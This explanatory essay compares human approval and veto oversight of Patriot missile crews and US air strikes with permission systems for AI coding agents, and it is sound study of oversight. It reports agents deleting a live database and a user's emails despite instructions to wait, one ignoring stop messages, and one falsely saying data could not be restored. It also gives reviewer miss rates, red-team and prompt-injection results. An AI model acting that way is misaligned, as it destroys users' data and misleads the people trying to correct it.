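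According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries under the director's command were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor turned on its seeker as it approached, searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It destroyed the jet and killed the pilot.

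The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a somewhat different version, based on Central Command's findings, in which the operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. In both versions, three groups were watching and none stopped the shot. More watchers don't add much protection if they all rely on the same mistaken track.

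The improvised gate had a flaw that could easily recur with AI agents. People approved actions with an order they also gave for another reason, and that order released whatever the automatic mode had pending. For example, a developer might stop a coding agent by revoking its permission to change files, but leave the deletion of the 214 files in its queue. If the developer restores the permission the next morning so that the agent can fix a typo, the deletion will also run, although the developer didn't mean to approve it.

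An Army board of inquiry recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, which it held the evidence at the time was enough to justify. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18. To use the veto, the director would have had to realise that an order to get ready had led to a missile launch, then work out that the target was false before the missile hit.

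The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This restored a real approval gate, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily Iraq fired no more missiles for it to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

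### Too early or too late

The Patriot crews were short of time, but the people in Dekker and Woods's study had no time limit and still couldn't agree on how to step in. The study examined a proposed form of air traffic control in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. Four controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot learned the proposed rules, then worked through an imagined incident together using still radar pictures.

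Two streams of air traffic were about to cross when one aircraft's radio failed, just after its pilot reported starting to climb. Its altitude reporting might have failed too. Nobody could tell how high the aircraft was, or whether it would head for its home base or land at the nearest airport.

One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft at once. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. Taking over only the nearest aircraft could bring them into conflict with the ones behind. If every pilot had to announce each manoeuvre, the messages would overwhelm a busy controller. A general warning seemed of little use when nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. The group chose none of these options and suggested that the pilots could see the problem better than the controllers could.

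Dekker and Woods conclude that a supervisor who manages by exception is in a double bind. An air traffic controller who steps in early does not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many of them on little evidence, and pilots and airlines will resist. The evidence is better later, but the controller then has to take over as the situation worsens and may have time to instruct only a few aircraft.

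Experience may not solve this, because a controller who steps in early never finds out whether the problem would have resolved without intervention. After enough apparently needless interventions, controllers may start waiting longer, until a near miss frightens them into acting early again. An automatic alarm has the same difficulty, because its designer must choose a threshold, and the alarm will typically go off too early to be informative or too late to be useful.

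This was a small study of a system that didn't exist, and its six participants were discussing a radar picture, which is very different from working in a control room. Dekker and Woods report that other incidents in the same series produced the same trade-offs. They also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, which described supervisors who couldn't tell whether the controls were already correcting a fault. Unsure whether stepping in would interfere, the supervisors often let the fault get worse.

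A developer who watches a coding agent can end up in the same position. If the agent starts deleting tables from a database, it may be about to rebuild them from a backup, and stopping it could needlessly leave the job half finished. But by the time the developer knows why the agent is deleting them, the data may be gone. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine report continuously on how much difficulty it is having with the task, instead of staying silent until an alarm goes off. A coding agent could, for example, report that its first two attempts had failed and that its next one would delete something.

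### What watching does to people

People must be paying attention before they can make any of these decisions. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little is happening. The general who commissioned the Army's study of the Patriot shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can fill one in without thinking.

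Looking at the right information isn't enough either. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. A quarter diagnosed faults by hand, and the rest had one of three automated aids. The simplest gave only a diagnosis, the next also listed the repairs to make, and the most advanced carried out the repairs once the student confirmed them. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it.

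The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students working by hand got the same fault wrong. The share who followed the bad advice was 43% with the simplest aid, 50% with the middle one and 36% with the most advanced. These differences are too small to show that more automation made people more likely to follow bad advice.

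Eleven of the 18 students who missed the error had opened every reading they needed to catch it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. So a log showing that a supervisor opened the right screen doesn't prove that they took in what was on it.

Automation also affected how well people did the job themselves. When the researchers took the aids away, students who had used the two simpler ones controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start, presumably because they had practised. Those who had used the most advanced aid did slightly worse. The effect was weak, but it appeared after only two hours of automated work.

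According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers' training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for the 12 years since the first Gulf War, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

None of this proves that a veto makes people more passive than an approval gate does. Even Manzey and colleagues' most advanced aid needed the student's confirmation before acting. They also describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others, using a similar task, in which one aid recommended repairs and another carried them out unless the person vetoed them. People with the veto version coped better when the automation later failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The result isn't conclusive, because the two groups were under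 different time pressure and practice had a strong effect. Still, some people may check more carefully when they know the machine is about to act, at least during a short experiment.

Researchers also disagree about how much better people could have done. Hawley blames the Army for giving crews too little training and experience, and argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. *Machine Failing* replies that even experienced operators would have had little time or information to overrule Patriot, and attributes the accidents to software designed with too little input from soldiers.

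The Tornado evidence partly supports Hawley, since a crew trained to wait would probably have seen the aircraft reclassified. In the F/A-18 case, the display showed a missile that wasn't there, so better software would have helped more than better training. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, which it said would require new software and displays as well as new training.

### Agents that didn't stop

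In two well-known incidents with AI agents, the human veto failed at different steps. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. He found out afterwards. The veto failed at the first step, noticing the action, because he had no warning.

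The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked. A user who believed this message would have given up while the veto window was still open. People who supervise an agent often depend on its own messages to learn what it has done and whether they can undo it, so a false message can stop them from using a veto they still have.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails she could delete or archive, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software had to condense the conversation to fit its model's text limit. Yue reported that this lost the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting her emails. She saw this on her phone and sent several messages telling it to stop, but it carried on.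 She had to run to the computer hosting the agent to shut it down.

Yue quickly noticed the problem, understood it, decided to object and sent a message to stop the agent, but the message didn't work. A chat message stops an agent only if the agent reads it and complies, whereas shutting down the program works whatever the agent does. A stop button on a phone is therefore much more useful if it shuts down the program directly.

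Both users thought they had an approval gate because they had told the agent to ask first, but no software enforced it. When the agent ignored or lost the instruction, they could only veto its actions, which they hadn't prepared to do. In the deletion example, telling the agent "ask me before you delete anything" gives much weaker protection than a rule in Claude Code that blocks the delete command until the developer answers.

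These two incidents drew attention because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often a veto fails. But an agent can delete a database faster than a person can read the command, and in most of the cases that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent had also acted before the user noticed.

People who are watching do step in. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users, even though they let it do more without asking. So handing over more of the work doesn't always make people inattentive, and practice may teach them when to look. But many interruptions probably just correct the agent's approach or add something the user forgot to mention, so the interruption rate doesn't measure what share of harmful actions users catch.

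An interruption also requires someone to be at the screen while the agent works. Lemkin could recover his data after the deletion because Replit had kept an earlier version of the database. If an agent runs from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., a veto is of little use unless someone can still undo the agent's actions in the morning.

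## Can software do the approving?

An automated reviewer can check each risky action before the agent takes it, even at 3 a.m. A developer who is asleep at that hour could at best undo the damage in the morning. The best-documented example is the model that checks the agent's actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code lets some actions through without review. The agent can read and search files and do whatever the user's standing permissions cover. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions, such as one for running any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. The agent can also edit most files inside the project folder, since developers can usually reverse those edits through version control.

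Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most terminal commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it goes over the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one is rarely needed.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these because the agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had "implicitly approved" a deletion. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made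 it up.

When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the explanations and file contents, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. When Anthropic withheld those and the user's messages, the reviewer missed the least overreach but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user's consent has to be specific. For example, telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) isn't enough, because the user also has to name the branch. The default rules also block the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, so a request to tidy up a project shouldn't be enough for it to erase the 214 old files.

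When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### The first error rates

Anthropic published the first error rates in March 2026, after testing the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

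| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the quick check alone would block about 85 harmless actions for every harmful one it received, compared with about four when both checks are used.

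The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might try to force-push. The reviewer would flag the force-push as dangerous but treat the request as permission for it. It also sometimes treated one earlier approval as consent to a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

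### Red-teaming and real sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the ones that got past the reviewer to strengthen it, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried attacks Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught.

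Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses, whereas the earlier 17% came from agents that overreached while trying to help, so the 7% and the 17% aren't directly comparable.

Among flagged Claude Code sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested. This comparison is harder to interpret, because users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random.

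The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so a difference in flagging could explain some or all of the gap. The figures are still some evidence that auto mode isn't much worse than manual approval as people use it in practice.

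### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released an equivalent for Codex in April 2026. The agent works inside its sandbox without review, and a separate Codex agent decides whether it may do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

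OpenAI made the opposite choice about what the reviewer sees. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can read the agent's visible messages and command results, and can occasionally look things up itself, but it can't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but it also reads more text that might mislead it. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

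The reviewer approved about 99% of the requests in that example, more than the 97% approved by Claude Code's human users. As with people, the approval rate doesn't show whether the reviewer is careless. In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

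Anthropic paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. According to Anthropic, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so almost all of the difference came from the agents. The test is better evidence for Auto-review, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol had full access. Some of the improvement over full access may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. OpenAI also updated Auto-review after the test.

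### Independent tests with vague instructions

Researchers outside the companies have found much higher miss rates on instructions that leave out something important. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 such tasks, such as cleaning up old files without saying exactly which ones. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, partly because it doesn't review edits inside the project. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did check and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the different workload and don't see a contradiction.

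In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. The third, Qwen Code, used the same model for both the agent and the reviewer.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
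| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

On these tasks, none of the reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The rates aren't a fair way to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only the actions its own agent proposed.

The reviewers had little chance of getting many of these cases right. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old test results for a range of tickets, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's results. The benchmark counted this as out of scope, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer to delete only the user's own results.

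Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change. On the same recorded actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers blocked only 2% or 3% of permitted actions. Switching to a stronger reviewing model had not produced this improvement. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

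The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. Even so, the result suggests that any automated reviewer can check every request equally thoroughly but can't use a fact that nobody has written down. A developer who reads a request to delete the 214 files, by contrast, may remember that a colleague still needs some of them.

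Some errors remained even when the rule was explicit. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk. It approved 16 of them, usually because their effects seemed limited or reversible.

### A gate for the agent, exceptions for the human

For the agent, a software reviewer is still a gate, because the agent needs approval before it takes a reviewed action. If the reviewer returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

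In auto mode, Claude Code shows the user which actions the reviewer blocked and lets them approve one after all, but it doesn't tell them about the actions the reviewer is about to allow. A user who isn't watching therefore has no real chance to veto those actions. Turning on auto mode amounts to a standing permission for whatever the reviewer approves. This arrangement resembles the management by exception that Taylor described in 1911, except that a model, rather than a human assistant, picks out the unusual cases.

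This arrangement would work well if people took more care over a few exceptions than over a constant stream of requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence that they may not. In the study, people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

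One group of people reviewed every action and approved or refused each one. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to people for review, including all seven that went too far. Seeing fewer prompts didn't make this second group stricter. They approved 46.1% of those seven actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything.

Nothing real was at stake, and some participants may simply have wanted the lounge pass. The prompts described each action without warning that it went beyond the task. People might pay more attention to an exception if the screen showed why the software had flagged it.

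### The case for automated review

The strongest argument for automated review is that many users have no working alternative. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with nearly all prompts switched off. For those users, a reviewer that misses 17% of overreach still stops the other 83%. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, software also did far better than people who were asked for permission. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

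The reviewer has also stopped some serious mistakes inside Anthropic. After an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and delete training jobs running on hundreds of chips. These are selected successes, but they show the kind of harm an unchecked agent could do overnight.

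### Shared errors

In Claude Code, one Claude model normally reviews another, so the two may make the same mistakes. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer keeps the agent from persuading it, but both models could still misread a vague request in the same way.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false statement. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false statements that both accept is

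p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a company adds a second reviewer to auto mode, and each reviewer misses 17% of overreach. If their errors were independent, 2.9% of overreach would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family under one method of reading their internal activity, 8.0% would get past both. With 0.26, the figure for models from different families, 6.6% would.

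So choosing a reviewer from another company may help less than one would hope. In the study, mixing model families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% by that method, but slightly increased them by another. These figures are only suggestive, because judging whether a statement is true is much simpler than reviewing an agent's actions.

### Vendors that test their own products

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the agents, build the reviewers and publish most of the evidence that the reviewers work. They also benefit when customers let agents run for longer. Anthropic did publish an unfavorable result, its reviewer's 17% miss rate, and hired outsiders to attack the product, but it chose which tests to commission.

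The independent studies have the opposite limitation, because their tasks were deliberately vague. No outside study has yet tested ordinary work by randomly assigning sessions to a human or software approver. Meanwhile, Willison is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on the reviewer's judgement.

### The approvals that nobody reads

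*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems, compares them with five commercial agents, and finds large gaps in transparency and user control. The most worrying gap with automated review is that users can't tell a wrongly approved action from a correctly approved one. They get no message about either, and may learn of a mistake only from the damage.

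This also makes the reviewer harder to improve. Anthropic took some of its 52 real cases from sessions where employees had refused an action. As people refuse fewer actions themselves, that source will shrink.

Spot checks would help only a little. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer misses 17% of those, it approves a harmful action about once in every 5,900 actions. A developer who read 50 random actions a week would come across one roughly every two years. Companies could learn more by planting dangerous test commands, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many the reviewer approves.

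## How does authority pass from permission to veto?

Many Claude Code users had already stopped approving the agent's actions themselves by the time Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default. Few of them probably did so in a single decision. They saved rules for one kind of command after another, or got tired of the prompts and turned them off. American commanders, by contrast, gained authority over air strikes mostly through written orders, some of which a later president reversed.

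### How Claude Code users stopped approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

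Once the approval prompts are gone, a user who stays at the screen has moved from approval-gated to veto-based oversight. That alone would increase interruptions somewhat, because a user who could stop the agent by refusing a prompt can now stop it only by interrupting.

Individual users may have changed less than these averages suggest. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have wanted fewer permission prompts from the start. Manual approval was also the default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may be users changing the settings to match their preferences.

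Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad in practice. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who wrote a standing permission let the agent do almost anything.

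Many people didn't use rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Anthropic then made auto mode the default. From 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. On 22 October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week. Administrators of its largest business accounts would get an email before the change reached their accounts.

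### Who approves an American air strike

The United States has rewritten its rules for strikes outside war zones several times since 2013, and each version put the decision at a different level. Before that, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, a leaked study found that strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 needed approval from seven decision makers, including the president, and any one of them could stop a strike by objecting.

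The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) formalized this. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) describes how a plan went from government lawyers through committees of senior officials to the president, who gave final approval. Each plan had to state how long the authority would last. A strike required "near certainty" that the target was present and no civilians would be hurt.

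Adding a named person to the target list worked differently. The head of the agency proposing the target could approve it if the other senior officials agreed unanimously and the agency head had received confirmation that the president knew. If the officials disagreed, or the target was American, the president decided. So for most names the president in effect held a veto, and not objecting counted as consent. Requiring confirmation that the president knew removed the main weakness of the Navy's "unless otherwise directed" messages.

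President Trump replaced the 2013 rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies now sought approval for "operating principles", which could cover a persistent campaign and specified what level of official would approve each operation. These principles gave standing permission for a whole class of strikes. The president still had to approve action against a terrorist group that no earlier proposal covered, and in certain other cases. The new rules kept the near-certainty standard for civilians but gave agencies more time to report results to senior officials. The 2013 rules required a first report within 48 hours of each operation, while the 2017 rules allowed 14 days after an operation or an entire campaign had ended.

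President Biden took much of this authority back in 2022. The White House (2022) told Congress that the new policy followed an extensive review of existing delegations. Under the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, the president approved every named target and a plan for each country, and the 48-hour reports resumed. Miller, in *New Biden counterterror strategy puts limits on drone use*, reported that this restored the rules of the late Obama years. The policy was stricter than the 2013 text on named targets, because agency heads could no longer approve them. Kokotakis (2023), in *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums*, notes that the policy didn't cover Iraq and Syria. Strikes in self-defence were also exempt.

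In February 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that returned approval of some airstrikes to senior officers. According to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, they no longer had to ask the White House before striking targets that already had an official terrorist designation. Military leaders had complained that the old process was too slow. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* also describes an end to case-by-case approval from Washington. The government didn't publish the directive. When Lamothe, of the Washington Post, asked about it, the Pentagon pointed to Hegseth's one-word post on X, "Correct."

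### What happened when commanders in Iraq gained authority

In Iraq, a war zone, the authority to approve strikes had been moving down the ranks separately. Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016) reports that nearly all American strikes there that might endanger civilians had once needed approval from a four-star commander in Florida. By April 2016, commanders on the ground could approve some of them.

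A directive of 26 December 2016 went further. The Washington Times (2017) attributes it to Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition fighting Islamic State (ISIS). According to The Cipher Brief, his superiors had allowed him to delegate approval of "certain strikes", probably those with a high risk to civilians, and he did so. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq Airstrike Vetting Changes Raise Concerns* (2017) adds that some strikes no longer had to go through the coalition's "strike cell" in Baghdad, which confirmed that the enemy was present and advised on targeting.

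Pilots still needed a coalition officer and an Iraqi officer to approve every strike. But once those officers approved a delegated strike, it now went ahead unless Townsend stepped in. Delegation often has this effect, because it leaves approval to people lower in the hierarchy and gives those above them only a veto.

Reports of civilian harm then rose. The Washington Times, citing coalition figures, gives 27 reported incidents with civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria in January 2017, up from 12 in December. On 17 March, a strike aimed at two snipers in west Mosul killed at least 105 civilians. Time cites an estimate by Airwars, a London monitoring group, that American-led strikes killed as many as 1,062 civilians that August.

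The timing fits the view that delegation caused some of this harm, but a lot else changed in the same months. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reports that coalition aircraft released more than 7,000 weapons in January and February, the most in any two months of the campaign. More strikes would produce more casualties even if officers checked each one as carefully as before. The assault on west Mosul began on 19 February, and the Mosul Study Group's *What the Battle for Mosul Teaches the Force* describes dense urban fighting against an enemy that used civilians as shields. A new president had also taken office and given the Pentagon more freedom.

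The March strike itself is weak evidence against delegation, because the request went through an approval gate and the person operating it lacked the most important fact. CENTCOM, the American command responsible for the region, found that the request went through a strike cell in Erbil. The cell's staff assessed enemy activity and checked what they knew about where civilians lived, but they didn't know that more than 100 people were sheltering in the building. Townsend said the decision took minutes, with no time for an independent check, and the coalition blamed the blast on ISIS.

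A more senior officer might have found it out. According to the Pentagon's law of war manual, which The Cipher Brief cites, senior commanders tend to understand the wider situation better and have more resources for extra precautions. Human Rights Watch argued that the new procedure left less time and information for protecting civilians, though it also named the faster pace and the crowded city as possible causes. However, retired General Jack Keane told The Cipher Brief that operations had become more effective because commanders no longer had to check with higher authorities.

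To settle the question, someone would need to compare casualties per strike for similar strikes approved by officers at different levels. The public figures are too rough for this. CIVIC and InterAction's *Protection of Civilians in Mosul* (2017) found no comprehensive public estimate that even separated deaths caused by the coalition from those caused by Iraqi forces or ISIS. Fewer checks probably did some harm, but the size of the effect is unknown.

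The 2025 change will be just as hard to assess. A senior defence official told CBS News that it inherently raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. But according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Hegseth also replaced the top military lawyers and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. If casualties rise, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase comes from the change in who approves strikes.

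### What moves authority

Habit can shift authority without any change to the rules. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". The practitioner still answered the prompts, so formally a human was deciding everything.

Workload has a similar effect on people who still care. Another practitioner, who had three hours to deliver some work, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Anthropic's data on other companies' agents suggest that long tasks cause the same problem. Humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says this is partly because nobody can practically approve every step of a long task.

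Standing permissions tend to remain in force after the reason for them has passed. A developer who lets the agent run any Python program, to avoid approving each test run, has also allowed it to delete the 214 files with a short Python script. Auto mode suspends such a rule, but the rule applies again once the user switches to another mode, so a permission granted in the spring can be in force in the autumn without anyone renewing it.

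Each delegation also sets a precedent for the next. In Iraq, the December 2016 directive passed down an authority that had already been delegated from CENTCOM's headquarters in Florida, so it was a much smaller step than delegating it directly from a four-star general to the front. In March 2017 General Joseph Votel, the head of CENTCOM, told Congress that the rules of engagement had not been relaxed. The Washington Times reports that he also described delegation "down to the tactical edge", which had begun under Obama. The policies of Trump's first term were also a precedent for the 2025 directive.

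Emergency measures can become permanent. On 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorised military force with no end date. The strike policies of 2017 and 2022 both still list that authorisation among the president's principal powers to use force. It gave power to the president, not to field commanders. The Army's lasting reliance on Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War is a closer parallel to an AI agent.

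Changing a default shifts authority for the most people at once. Before August 2026, someone who installed Claude Code and never opened the settings approved most of the agent's actions. For someone who does the same today, software handles most of those approvals.

### How authority moves back

Better communications have often moved decisions up the chain of command. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* dates this change in navies to about the 1980s, when headquarters began to get a more complete picture than any single ship could. Ships near contested waters now send large amounts of data to headquarters, which works out how to respond.

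Commanders can also take authority back because its use has become too harmful. In March 2010 General Stanley McChrystal barred coalition troops in Afghanistan from night raids unless Afghan forces were present. According to The Cipher Brief, he thought the raids worked but hurt Afghans' view of the coalition too much. The 2022 strike policy is a broader example because it returned a whole class of decisions to the president.

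Developers mostly hand over authority one permission at a time. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4% of respondents refused blanket permissions and preferred to answer each request. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

### Creep or earned trust?

Anthropic thinks its experienced users still exercise oversight. On its reading, new users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. It takes experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same data, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

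Anthropic's figures for its own staff support the idea of earned trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic interprets a rise in interruptions among its customers as a sign of good monitoring, and a fall in interventions among its staff as a sign of good performance. Both interpretations may be right, since the groups and the measures differ.

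The reasons people interrupt agents are more informative than the number of interruptions. Anthropic reports that people made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Its list of common reasons does not specifically include stopping the agent from doing something dangerous, though some corrections may have prevented harm.

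Trust based on evidence should also depend on which model is running. A new model has no record with the user, so a careful user might watch it more closely for a while, or give it more freedom if tests showed it was better. But Anthropic found that the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that growing trust is one of several causes, though habit would produce the same steady growth.

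*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, found signs of both justified trust and carelessness in interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115. While 31.8% watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably, 76.6% still took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. These figures come from volunteers describing their own behavior, and people may not notice all their lapses. The study concludes that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as proof of what a user wants, because the user may just have been tired or in a hurry.

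Four questions help to tell creep from sound delegation. Did someone decide on the change as a whole? Did they record it? Did they have evidence that it was safe? Can they reverse it?

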